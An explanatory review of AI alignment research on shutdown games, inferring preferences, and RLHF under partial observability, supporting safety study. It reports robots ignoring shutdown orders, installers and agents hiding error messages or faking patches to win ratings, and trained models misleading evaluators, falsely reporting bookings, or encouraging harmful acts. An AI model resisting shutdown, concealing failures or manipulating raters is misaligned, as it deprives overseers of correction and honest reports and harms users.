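A robot that has no idea what people want can't do much for them, so designers can't solve the problem by making it as uncertain as possible. Uncertainty reduced the robot's usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from. The result also assumes that the person is the robot's only source of information about the objective. If the robot has other sources, it might do better by disabling the switch, learning what it needs from them, and then deciding for itself.

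Later researchers have made the game's mathematics more rigorous. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), the action's value is drawn at random at the start, while *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) treats the person's behaviour as a signal about their preferences. In both versions, the case for waiting still depends on how sure the robot is and how rational it thinks the person is.

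### Errors that remove the reason

The robot also needs to be uncertain about the right things. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a game in which a safe action is worth 1 and a risky one is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. Only the person knows which. In 10% of games, a programming error flips a sign in the robot's reward function, so the robot calculates 54 where the true value is −50.

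With the error, the robot thinks the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so nothing the person says about their preferences can change the robot's choice. It takes the risky action and then, for the same reason, ignores an order to shut down. This loses 50 in 5% of games, an average of 2.5 per game. The other 95% of games can't make up for that, since none is worth more than 2.

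Carey then hard-coded the robot to obey shutdown orders. The person could now order the safe action and shut the robot down if it disobeyed, for an average of 0.9. This stopped working when Carey gave the robot a route around the place where the shutdown button worked, because a faulty robot took it. A large reward for shutting down made even a working robot shut down. When the reward instead equalled what the robot expected to get by continuing, the robot accepted shutdown if the detour even slightly reduced its total reward, and avoided shutdown if the detour even slightly increased it.

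*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as a special case of an assistance game like CIRL. A solution must make the system turn off when told to, neither block nor cause its own shutdown, and otherwise do its job well. Carey's faulty robots failed on each of these requirements. He recommended a small, simple shutdown module that developers could verify separately and that would work even if the rest of the system was badly wrong.

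Testing would probably reveal an error as extreme as a flipped sign, but a misspecified prior could be harder to notice. If a medical assistant assigns zero probability to a patient caring about cost, no number of complaints about the price can raise that probability, since Bayes' rule multiplies the evidence by zero. The assistant would have to explain the complaints some other way, perhaps as confusion, and would then have less reason to listen to them.

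*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) is more optimistic. It argues that human interference is a credible signal that continuing may be catastrophic, and that an agent would have to care very little about human preferences to carry on after an emphatic warning. This is plausible for an agent that understands the warning. But Carey's robot cares only about the person's reward and still ignores the warning, because it has calculated that reward wrongly.

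### Preferences and mistakes look alike

Even a correctly programmed value learner has to decide which of a person's actions are mistakes. Suppose a customer always buys the cheapest laptop. They may want to save money and be good at it, they may have no preferences and buy it by reflex, or they may want to spend as much as possible but be so irrational that they always do the opposite. All three explanations predict the same purchases in every shop.

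In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) call the process that turns a person's wants into behaviour a planner. They proved that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. More observation doesn't show which reward function is right, because the proof already assumes that the AI system can predict everything the person will do. If the system then maximises the wrong reward, its loss can be at least half of the worst possible loss.

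Armstrong and Mindermann showed that preferring the simplest explanation, measured by the length of the shortest computer program that expresses it, fails too. A sensible explanation of a person's behaviour combines a reward function with a planner that mostly pursues it. Negating both describes a person who wants the opposite and consistently acts against those wants. This second explanation produces identical behaviour, and its program is barely longer.

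The explanation with no preferences may even be simpler than the sensible one, because it only has to reproduce the behaviour. The sensible one must also specify people's biases in detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what they will pay for chocolate more than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last claim but don't prove it.

A system trained to predict approval can predict a rating without knowing whether it reflects a preference or a mistake, but it reproduces the mistakes. A value learner has to tell the two apart, which requires extra assumptions about which preferences are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people must share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about when somebody else is being irrational.

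### What assumptions about biases can do

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) builds two such assumptions into an algorithm: people can have false beliefs, and they can give in to temptation. It models temptation with hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of something *d* days away by 1 + *kd*. With *k* = 1, $100 today beats $110 tomorrow, which feels like $55. But $110 in 31 days feels like $3.44 and beats $100 in 30 days, which feels like $3.23. Thirty days later, the same person will change their mind and take the $100.

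In one example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Beth has similar preferences but foresees the temptation, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. The algorithm calculates how probable many different combinations of preferences, beliefs and biases are, given the route.

The researchers then gave the algorithm a record of somebody who had eaten doughnuts twice and gone to the café once, by the longer route. It assigned a 59% probability to this person preferring the café, while a model without temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% (±7 percentage points) guessed that the person preferred the café, which is hardly distinguishable from an even split. Because the study compared the algorithm with other people's guesses, it couldn't show whether either was right about what the person wanted.

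A person's choices may also reflect false beliefs. If their route to the café passes a closed noodle shop, they may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed. The algorithm can account for this possibility, but the route alone may not confirm it.

### A patient who approves of the wrong drug

The same ambiguity can affect approval ratings. Suppose a patient has to choose between drug X, which is cheap and doesn't work, and drug Y, which is expensive and does. She approves of X. Two explanations fit:

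| What she wants | What she believes about X | Chance that she approves of X | Advice that serves her |
|---|---|---|---|
| To recover | It works | 90% | Take Y |
| To spend less | It doesn't work | 90% | Take X |

If a value learner starts with a probability of 50% for each explanation, her approval leaves the probabilities where they were:

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.5

Neither a hundred more ratings of the same kind nor a more accurate predictor of her ratings would change anything. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves a related limit. If every action that is best for a person's true goal is also best for another goal, seeing one of those actions can't make a standard value learner certain of the true goal, even if the person never makes mistakes.

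A system trained on her approval recommends X in both cases. A value learner that has detected the ambiguity can try to resolve it, and might do so by telling her about the drug trials and asking again. Suppose a patient who wants to recover would then choose Y 90% of the time, and one who wants to save money would choose it 10% of the time. If she switches to Y, the probability that she wants to recover rises from 50% to 90%. The system could also start with a higher probability that she wants to recover, since most patients presumably do.

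But telling the patient about the trials would also improve training on approval. If she wants to recover, she will rate Y more highly once she knows that X doesn't work. Part of value learning's advantage here therefore comes from better information, which either method can give her. Value learning adds a reason to find out whether she has misunderstood, because her rating isn't the goal.

### Wrong values compared with wrong approval

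Suppose the value learner wrongly concludes that the patient wants to recover whatever the cost, and orders Y without her approval when she can't afford it. Her objections may not stop the system if it is confident that she is confused. An approval-trained system wouldn't order Y against her wishes if it predicted her ratings correctly. This is the strongest reason to prefer approval, and it fits Christiano's expectation that approval-directed agents would fail gracefully. If people approve of the wrong thing, the resulting actions at least look acceptable, whereas a wrongly inferred value can lead to actions that nobody would accept.

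But an action that looks acceptable can still do great harm. The patient could take X, feel satisfied and go untreated until it was too late for Y to help. A drug with a fatal side effect that appears after ten years could get excellent ratings until then. Approval also keeps the system to actions that look acceptable only if a person has rated the action or their rating is predicted accurately. With overoptimisation, the system may do something that no person would have approved of, just as a mistaken value learner might.

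A value-learning system can also be required to get permission before it acts. The developer could make it propose a prescription and wait for a doctor's signature, whatever it has inferred about the patient. This would protect against obviously bad actions about as well as approval training does. The system could also still warn the patient about X, whereas an approval-trained system might get a lower rating for giving that warning.

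The argument for approval holds when a person reviews the action and can see what is wrong with it. Value learning has the advantage when the system can foresee harm that the person can't and its inferences about the person are good. Christiano's essay on Arbital describes a way to combine the two, in which the system would use what it has inferred about people to help them avoid errors while they deliberate, but they would still make the judgment themselves.

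### Preferences that the system can change

The standard CIRL game treats θ as fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when a person's preferences change and the system can influence them. In one example, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later, she asks for fast food. Her earlier and later preferences conflict, and inferring both correctly doesn't settle which the assistant should follow. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction may learn to soothe her health worries until she is happy with fast food.

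In another example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want more of them if the system turned him into a believer. Suppose the system adds up Bob's ratings, each based on what he wants at the time. Showing him conspiracy theories scores −100 at first and 100 at every later step, so converting him yields a positive total by the third step.

The system could instead use only Bob's original preferences. It would then leave him alone, but if he was already a believer when it learned his preferences, it would pull him back whenever he began to change his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. New ratings from Bob might not help, because as a believer he would ask for more of the same. Following someone's original preferences can also leave them with a life they hate. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet,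 but once he becomes one he can't stand it. A system that followed his original ambition would keep encouraging him to write.

Training on short-term approval can either discourage or encourage harmful influence. A one-step system has no reason to convert Bob if he rates the action before it changes him, because only the −100 counts. It does have a reason if he gives his rating afterward. Carroll and colleagues proved for a simple class of problems that a long enough horizon creates an incentive to change people whenever the changed person would give higher ratings on average. But a short horizon can favor clickbait, which gets a good immediate response and then erodes the user's trust. Only a longer horizon would capture that loss of trust, and avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

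Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found that each either risked undesirable influence or was too cautious to be practical. One cautious objective, which they proposed themselves, allows the system to act only if every version of the person would consider the result at least as good as the result of doing nothing. This protects Bob, because the only policy it allows in his case is to do nothing. But it would also stop a therapy chatbot from helping a patient out of unhealthy patterns of thought if the patient currently prefers to keep them.

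## When raters see only part of what happened

Even if a person's preferences never change, their ratings can mislead a system when they don't know what it did or what followed.

Sometimes the consequence comes after the rating. A customer who rates the shop's assistant at the checkout can't see a battery fail three weeks later. Reading the assistant's records might help them predict the failure, but they would have to wait to see it.

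Sometimes the consequence has already happened but the rater can't see it. An assistant might try to install a program, fail, and suppress the error message. The rater might never discover this by waiting, but would see it at once in the full log.

Sometimes the rater sees everything but doesn't understand it. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) gives the example of an attempted proof of a mathematical conjecture. A rater can read every line and still be unable to tell whether the proof is correct. More access won't help this rater, who needs more expertise or a good adviser.

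The cases can overlap. A reviewer might read insecure code without noticing the flaw, never see a warning that the assistant suppressed, and learn of the problem only after a break-in a year later.

### When mistaken ratings still favour the best action

Raters don't have to be right for approval training to work. Suppose the average rating of an action *a* is its true value plus an error:

rating(*a*) = value(*a*) + error(*a*)

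The best action, *a*\*, still gets the highest rating if, for every other action *a*,

error(*a*) − error(*a*\*) < value(*a*\*) − value(*a*)

In words, the rater mustn't overrate any other action, relative to the best one, by as much as the best one is really ahead.

Suppose two ways of repairing a database have true values of 0.8 and 0.5. If a reviewer underrates both by 0.3, the scores are 0.5 and 0.2, and one-step training still favours the better repair. If a reviewer scores the better repair correctly but overrates the other by 0.4, the scores are 0.8 and 0.9, and training favours the worse repair.

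A rater can therefore be ignorant of a great deal without doing harm. If a flood will destroy the database next year whichever repair the assistant chooses, failing to foresee it makes both ratings wrong by the same amount. The danger comes from actions that change the rater's error. For example, suppressing an error message raises the rating but leaves the database just as broken. The rater's error has to be the same for every action the system might find, including ones nobody has thought of.

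### The return the rater believes in

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) modeled this problem formally in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In their model, the system sees the full state of its environment at every step, while the rater sees only observations, such as the lines in a log. The rater then forms a belief, which assigns a probability to each sequence of events that could have produced those observations.

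Each course of events has a true return, which depends on everything that happened. The rater can't see the true return, so they judge by the believed return, which is the average return over the possibilities, weighted by how likely they think each one is. If a log contains nothing about a program, and the rater thinks there is a 30% chance that the assistant installed it (worth 1) and a 70% chance that it didn't (worth 0), the believed return is 0.3 whatever the assistant did.

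The model predicts the rater's choice between two logs with the same logistic formula as an ordinary reward model, but with believed returns in place of true ones. Lang and colleagues show that standard RLHF, given unlimited comparisons, learns the believed return up to a constant. Reinforcement learning then finds the policy with the highest average believed return. The result assumes that observations are deterministic, meaning that the same state always looks the same to the rater.

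In this model, the rater's belief depends on the log but not on which policy produced it. Lang and colleagues also consider a rater who knows the system's policy exactly, understands the environment and reasons perfectly about probabilities. This rater may misjudge the return of individual runs, but the errors average to zero. The rater could even calculate the policy's average return without the log. Real raters know far less, and training keeps changing the policy they would need to know.

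### Overestimation, underestimation and the theorem

For any single run, the rater's overestimation is the amount by which the believed return exceeds the true one, or 0 if it doesn't. Their underestimation is the amount by which the true return exceeds the believed one, or 0 if it doesn't. At most one of these can be positive in a given run, so

believed return − true return = overestimation − underestimation

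Averaging over all the runs that a policy π produces gives

J_obs(π) = J(π) + E⁺(π) − E⁻(π)

Here J_obs is the average believed return, J the average true return, E⁺ the average overestimation and E⁻ the average underestimation. A policy can raise its believed return by doing better work, by making the rater overestimate more, or by making the rater underestimate less.

Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing a policy with a reference policy. A policy shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation and its believed return are both higher than the reference policy's. It shows overjustification if its average underestimation and its true return are both lower.

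Correcting a rater's undue pessimism is usually good, but it is called overjustification when the real results also get worse. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who meets with an advisor for an hour a week. The student could describe last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the meeting planning what to do next. If the student instead spends the whole hour on details of last week's work, the advisor learns more about it, but they never discuss the next steps.

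Now let π\* be a policy with the highest true return and π̂ a policy with the highest believed return. Suppose that π̂ isn't truly the best and π\* doesn't look the best. Then π̂ has the higher believed return and π\* the higher true return:

J_obs(π̂) − J_obs(π\*) > 0 and J(π\*) − J(π̂) > 0

Adding these two inequalities and substituting the identity for each policy gives

[E⁺(π̂) − E⁺(π\*)] + [E⁻(π\*) − E⁻(π̂)] > 0

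At least one of the brackets must be positive, and both can be. If the first is positive, π̂ causes more overestimation than π\*, and since it also has the higher believed return, it shows deceptive inflation. If the second is positive, π̂ causes less underestimation than π\*, and since it has the lower true return, it shows overjustification.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, restate the result as a lower bound on the error, in which the sum of the two brackets must be at least the true return lost under π̂. A much worse policy can therefore look best only if the rater's errors are in its favour by at least that amount.

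The theorem applies to an idealised setting with deterministic observations, unlimited comparisons from a rater who follows the choice formula, and training that finds the policy with the highest believed return. It also assumes that the system can't write the rater's observations itself, so it doesn't cover an assistant that manages somebody's savings and falsely reports that they are growing. Lang and colleagues consider their model of the rater optimistic and expect problems in practice to be at least as bad.

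The word "deceptive" doesn't imply that the system intends to deceive anyone. Overestimation also isn't always a sign of failure. Lang and colleagues give an example in which the rater overestimates the best available policy.

### One installer hides errors and another proves too much

Two hypothetical examples show each failure separately. In the first, a successful installation is worth 1 and a failed one is worth 0. One installer succeeds 60% of the time and shows its errors when it fails. Another succeeds 50% of the time but suppresses all error messages. The rater takes a log with no errors as proof of success.

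The rater judges every run of the honest installer correctly, so that installer's believed return is 0.6. The installer that hides errors always produces a clean log, so its believed return is 1.0. The rater overestimates the result by one point in half of that installer's runs. Training therefore favours it, and the user gets a working program 50% of the time instead of 60%.

In the second example, a quiet installer succeeds 90% of the time and prints nothing whether it succeeds or fails. The rater therefore assumes a 50% chance of success, which underestimates the result by 0.5 in successful runs and overestimates it by 0.5 in failed ones. A verbose version also succeeds 90% of the time and prints enough to prove its results, but the long output lowers the user's return by 0.2 in every run. Training favours the verbose version because the rater believes its return is 0.7, compared with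 0.5 for the quiet one. The quiet version is actually better, with a true average return of 0.9 compared with 0.7.

| Installer | True return | Average overestimation | Average underestimation | Believed return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, succeeds 60% of the time | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Hides errors, succeeds 50% of the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Quiet, succeeds 90% of the time | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
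| Verbose, succeeds 90% of the time, costs 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |

Choosing the installer that hides errors over the honest one is deceptive inflation, and choosing the verbose installer over the quiet one is overjustification.

In the first example, no amount of general suspicion toward clean logs would make the rater rank the honest installer higher. If the rater learns to value every clean log at 0.6, the believed return for the installer that hides errors drops to 0.6, but the honest installer's drops to 0.36, because its successes produce clean logs too. The rater has to know which installer produced the log. They would then value a clean log at 1 from the honest installer and at 0.5 from the other, which gives the correct returns of 0.6 and 0.5.

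A clean log also contains no false statement, so a check for lies would miss the problem. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) proposes belief misalignment, a measure that might catch it. It compares a listener's beliefs about the things they care about with the truth, so it can detect a misleading impression that builds up from small hints over a long conversation.

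### How much suspicion is enough

Lang and colleagues' examples show how the result depends on the rater's trust. In one, an agent has installed graphics drivers and must decide whether to try installing CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on graphics chips. Success is worth 10 and prints a confirmation. Failure is worth -5, minus a further penalty, set here at 1, if the agent hides it. Not trying is worth 0. The agent can hide a failure by adding code to its command that discards any error message.

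If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the agent either didn't try or hid a failure. If the rater assigns probability *q* to a hidden failure, the rater's expected return for that log is −6*q*, compared with −5 for a visible failure. Training therefore favours hiding failures whenever *q* is below 5/6, or about 83%.

Strong suspicion can also do harm. Suppose the installation has a 10% chance of success, so trying is worth 1 − 4.5 = −3.5 on average and the best choice is to leave it alone. A rater who is 90% sure that silence conceals a failure values a silent log at −5.4. Since this is lower than −3.5, training favours trying openly, and the agent carries out an installation that will probably fail just to show that it isn't hiding anything.

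In another example, the agent can install NumPy, a numerical computing library for Python. This time a success is silent unless the agent asks for a long log, which lowers the value to the user by 1, and a failure prints an error. Success is worth 5 and failure is worth -1, each with a 50% chance, so trying quietly is worth 2 on average, while skipping the job is worth 0. A rater who is 90% sure that silence means a quiet success values a silent log at 4.5. Skipping the job also leaves a silent log, so an agent that skips gets 4.5 every time. An agent that tries quietly averages only 1.75, because half its runs end in a visible error. Training therefore favours the agent that does nothing, which shows both deceptive inflation and overjustification. If the rater instead thinks there is only a 10% chance that silence means a quiet success, training favours the long log.

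Lang and colleagues checked these calculations by training small reward models on choices from a simulated rater and working out the best policy for each one. The policy changed exactly where the theory predicted in the CUDA example, and in all but four of the settings they tried in the NumPy example. These experiments confirm the calculations but don't show how real people read logs.

A system can also inflate or justify things it didn't cause. In another example, a run starts in a good or bad state by chance. After a bad start, the policy with the highest believed return gives up some reward to reach a state that leaves raters unsure how the run started. After a good start, making that start visible may raise the believed return. Similarly, an assistant that inherits a corrupted disk could gain from hiding the damage, even though an honest report would cast no blame on it.

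### Reward models and short horizons don't remove the problem

A reward model trained on these ratings learns to predict the believed return. Suppose its input includes the complete record, with the suppressed error, while the raters saw only the clean log. Its training data then contains hidden failures that earned top scores, so the better it fits the data, the more reliably it will reward hidden failures. Lang and colleagues extend the argument to direct preference optimisation, a direct alignment algorithm, because it fits the same judgments.

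Shortening the horizon doesn't help either, because both failures can arise with a single decision. The installer, for example, can run its command and discard the errors in one action. Under MONA, an agent has no incentive to switch off logging early in a project so that its later mistakes get better ratings, but an action that hides its own result still earns a high rating immediately.

Lang and colleagues also prove that in some one-decision problems, no way of rating the observations leads to the best action. Suppose an assistant can leave a server alone, apply a fake security patch, or apply a real one. Only the real patch is worth having, but 5% of the time it fails and leaves the server visibly unpatched. The fake patch always makes the server look patched, and the rater can't tell it from a real one that worked.

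If the rater scores "looks patched" above "looks unpatched", the assistant does best with the fake patch, which looks patched 100% of the time, compared with 95% for the real one. If the rater scores them the other way round, the assistant does best by leaving the server alone. If the scores are equal, training doesn't favor any of the three. A more careful rater or a different scoring scale wouldn't help, because the rater needs an observation that distinguishes real patches from fake ones.

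### Working back from the rater's beliefs

If developers can't show raters more, they could try to account for what raters believe. Lang and Forré describe a 2017 experiment in which raters watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but it seemed to be holding it from the camera's angle, so the raters scored it well. A system trained directly on these ratings learns to place the hand in front of the ball. If the training method also models what the raters thought they saw, it can infer that they want the hand to grasp the ball.

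In the model of Lang and colleagues, each observation gives an equation. Suppose that in the NumPy example the rater thinks a silent log is equally likely to mean a quiet success or a skipped job, and values it at 2.5. Other runs with unambiguous logs show that skipping is worth 0. If *x* is the value of a quiet success, then

0.5*x* + 0.5 × 0 = 2.5

so *x* = 5. The system now knows that quiet success is what the user wants, and it no longer has to pay for a long log or skip the job.

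The CUDA example has no such solution. A successful installation prints the same confirmation whether or not the agent's command would have discarded errors. Suppose the rater thinks the two commands are equally likely and values the confirmation at 10. Success might be worth 10 with either command, or 0 with the honest command and 20 with the error-hiding one. The average is 10 in both cases, so the rater would make the same choices. A system that settled on the second set of values would use the error-hiding command.

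Lang and colleagues define the ambiguity as the set of changes to the return that could come from different rewards for individual states but would leave the rater's expected return the same for every observation. They prove that even unlimited comparisons can't rule out such a change. If the only such change is zero, the comparisons determine the return up to a constant, which is enough to identify the best policy.

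They tested the idea in four versions of the two examples where standard RLHF chose the wrong policy. Training that accounted for the rater's beliefs found the best policy in three. In one of those three, the theory predicted that some ambiguity would remain, and they attributed the success to luck. They also constructed a problem in which some returns that fit the ratings perfectly lead to worse behaviour than standard RLHF does.

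A developer would never know a rater's beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that, where there is no ambiguity, small enough errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return. How small they need to be depends on the problem. In the equation above, assuming a 49% belief in quiet success when the true figure is 50% changes the inferred value from 5 to 5.1. The ratings are least reliable as evidence about explanations that the rater hardly considers. If the rater gives quiet success a 5% chance, they value silence at 0.25, and a developer who assumes 4% will infer 6.25 instead of 5.

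Errors can also start earlier, in the developer's model of how the environment works. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) traces how these errors distort the inferred beliefs about what happened, then the features of each run, and finally the learned reward.

### Beliefs about features instead of whole histories

Lang and Forré describe a rater's beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a piece of code is valid or has a security hole, because nobody reading a log of several thousand lines assigns a probability to every possible sequence of events. The return is the sum of the features, each multiplied by how much the rater likes or dislikes it. This version also covers raters who see everything but misunderstand it, because they can be wrong about which features are present.

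In their example, a reviewer judges code by four features: vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One valid block of code contains a vulnerability, but the reviewer overlooks it and notices none in the other blocks. The ratings then contain no information about how the reviewer feels about vulnerabilities. A learned return could reward or punish vulnerabilities and fit the ratings equally well.

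Adding a single block in which the reviewer does notice a vulnerability solves the problem. With made-up scores, suppose they give 1 to a block they consider valid and otherwise unremarkable, and −4 to a valid block in which they spot a vulnerability. A vulnerability must then be worth −5. If the system knows that the first block also contained a vulnerability, which the reviewer missed, it can use the reviewer's own judgment of the second block to work out that the first deserves −4, not 1.

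This works in general only if the rater's beliefs about the examples together contain enough information to reconstruct the features of any possible run. In particular, the rater must notice each kind of problem at least some of the time, unless the developer has other information about how much the rater minds it. The developer must also know which problems the rater missed.

Lang and Forré relax the last requirement somewhat. A developer doesn't need the rater's exact list of features if a richer model can represent the same features, beliefs and judgments and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest that the internal activations of a capable language model might serve as this richer model, since researchers have found that many human concepts correspond to simple directions in such activations.

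The proposal uses two versions of the language model. One reads only what the rater saw and, ideally, misses what the rater would miss. Developers train a simple reward function on its activations to predict the ratings. They apply the same reward function to the activations of the other version, which reads the full record. If the rater only lacked information, the first version can be the same model with the missing parts removed from its input. If the rater lacked understanding, Lang and Forré suggest prompting the model to think like a typical evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable copy of it.

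They describe imitating the rater's understanding as the most speculative part of the plan and offer no experiments. A model told to think like a human evaluator might write what the evaluator would write while still representing the vulnerability internally. The reward function would then learn from features the rater never noticed, and the correction would fail.

Li and colleagues object that belief models need a handwritten list of possible beliefs, which is unrealistic for open-ended work in ordinary language. They propose training a second model, the monitor, to read the full record and describe any deception it finds. A verifier checks the monitor's claims, and the agent loses reward for each confirmed one. In the earlier example, the installer that hides errors has a believed return of 1.0 and conceals a failure in half its runs. If the monitor exposes every concealed failure, a penalty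 of more than 0.8 for each brings that installer's score below the honest installer's 0.6.

Li and colleagues prove that a large enough penalty makes the agent honest if the verifier is perfect, or if its errors are too small to rank a false claim above a true one. The monitor needs the complete record and must be able to understand it. It can therefore find a suppressed error, but it can't observe a battery failure that hasn't happened yet, and it may miss a security hole as easily as a human reviewer would.

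### What value learning would need to know

A value learner learns from the same incomplete ratings. If it assumes the rater saw everything, it will treat five stars for a hidden failure as evidence that the rater likes hidden failures, which is the mistake standard RLHF makes. To do better, it needs information about what the rater saw, how they interpreted it, and what actually happened.

The learner may also lack information that the person has. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) studies games in which a person and an assistant share a goal and each see only part of the world. If the person objects to an installation that looks successful to the assistant, they may have misread the log, or they may have seen the program crash when they opened it. An assistant that always assumes the person misread the log will overrule them even when they know something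 it doesn't.

Inferring beliefs and preferences together from behaviour is hard because many combinations of them fit the same data. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts the unknowns in a standard model of decision-making. With ten possible states and three actions, a complete description of someone's behaviour provides 20 independent numbers, while their rewards, discount factor and beliefs about what each action leads to involve 321 unknowns. Some predictions about how the person would behave in new circumstances are the same under every explanation that fits, but others differ.

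Raters' beliefs are easier to identify when the rewards are known. A developer could therefore start with tasks whose goal nobody disputes, such as installing a program that either runs or doesn't. The scores raters give to clean logs in those tasks would indicate how likely they think a clean log is to mean success. The value learner could use this estimate to interpret ratings in tasks where the person's preferences are unknown, provided raters read logs the same way there.

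## Approval ratings and real results in language models

In theory, a rater who sees only a log with no errors can give full marks to a failed installation. Experiments and deployed chat assistants show how often people make this mistake when they rate language models, and whether training the models makes it more common.

A bad answer can get a high rating for two reasons, apart from errors in a reward model's predictions. The rater may not know a relevant fact, or may not have time to work it out, and would lower the rating after learning it. The rater may also enjoy being flattered or agreed with, and would then keep the high rating even after learning all the facts.

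### Three minutes to check an answer

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder to spot. They trained 7-billion-parameter language models on two tasks. In the first, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote programs to solve difficult coding problems.

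The researchers hired 35 people, many of them teachers, writers, editors or students, to judge the reading answers, with three minutes for each answer. Ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. For each task, the evaluators judged the answers the model gave to 250 questions before and after RLHF, without knowing which version had written them. They earned more for correct judgments.

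During training, the reward came from a substitute for human judgment. For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on data from Chatbot Arena, where people compare replies from different models, and the other on people's judgments of similar arguments. They had too few human ratings for the programming task, so they rewarded the model if its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. A pilot study had shown that human evaluators mostly wrote simple tests too.

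| Source of the reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading: Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading: judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming: two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while the share of correct answers barely changed. The last column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, which makes the comparison fair. In the second row, the evaluators ended up wrong on the reading questions more than half the time, which is worse than random guessing. Their error rate there also rose by more than their approval rate, which implies that they also rejected more of the correct answers.

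The student evaluators put slightly more effort into checking programs from the trained model, spending 558 seconds against 540 and writing slightly more tests. But the trained model's programs were tangled and hard to read, so the evaluators had to rely on those tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set of tests for the problem. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test. On the reading task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers.

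These raters lacked time more than information. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, far more than most people can read in three minutes, and no rater would knowingly have approved a wrong answer. Errors in predicting human approval seem a weaker explanation, at least for the programs, because the two-test reward agreed with human verdicts almost as well as evaluators agreed with each other.

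Researchers now dispute how much of the result comes from RLHF itself. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the result, because the bugs made the training unrealistic and very easy to hack. When they corrected the bugs for one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claim. A forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, adds that an AI model found truncated inputs and possible faults in the training algorithm, though the writer hadn't checked these findings.

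Chandna and colleagues criticise the training and don't question the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. The evaluators' mistakes are therefore still evidence that people with little time can find one model's errors much harder to catch than another's. But the trained models may be a poor guide to what a properly working RLHF system would produce.

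### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied feedback from users instead of hired evaluators. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already gone through safety training, and trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users played by other language models. The conversations started from about 128,000 invented prompts and were scored over one or two turns.

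In one set of conversations, the assistant tried to make a booking, such as a flight, and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned the error, so it learned to claim the booking had gone through. In another set, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to take drugs, steal or hurt somebody, and gave it good ratings when it supported them. The chatbot learned to encourage them within a few rounds of training.

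Not every therapy user would realistically reward such advice, so the researchers reduced the share who did. Even when it was only 2%, the model learned to recognise those users from their background descriptions and gave them harmful advice while treating the others properly. A random sample of 100 conversations would include, on average, about two with these users. The trained model scored the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

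Attempts to fix the problem had mixed results. Adding safety examples did little for the therapy chatbot, even when they made up to 75% of the training data. When another language model removed harmful conversations before training, the booking assistant stopped lying about its success but learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather.

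The booking assistant exploits users' lack of information, since they probably would not have praised it if they had seen the error. The therapy users got the support they had asked for, so their ratings reflect a preference for validation. It is unknown whether real people would stand by such ratings, because simulated users never live with the results of the advice.

A one-step horizon wouldn't have helped the therapy users, since the chatbot was rewarded for a single reply. It might have helped in a third set of conversations, where users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. If they tried it, they had a good experience and rated the assistant's next reply more highly. The assistant learned to leave the risks out of its first reply. Under MONA, the later rating wouldn't count toward the reward for that first reply.

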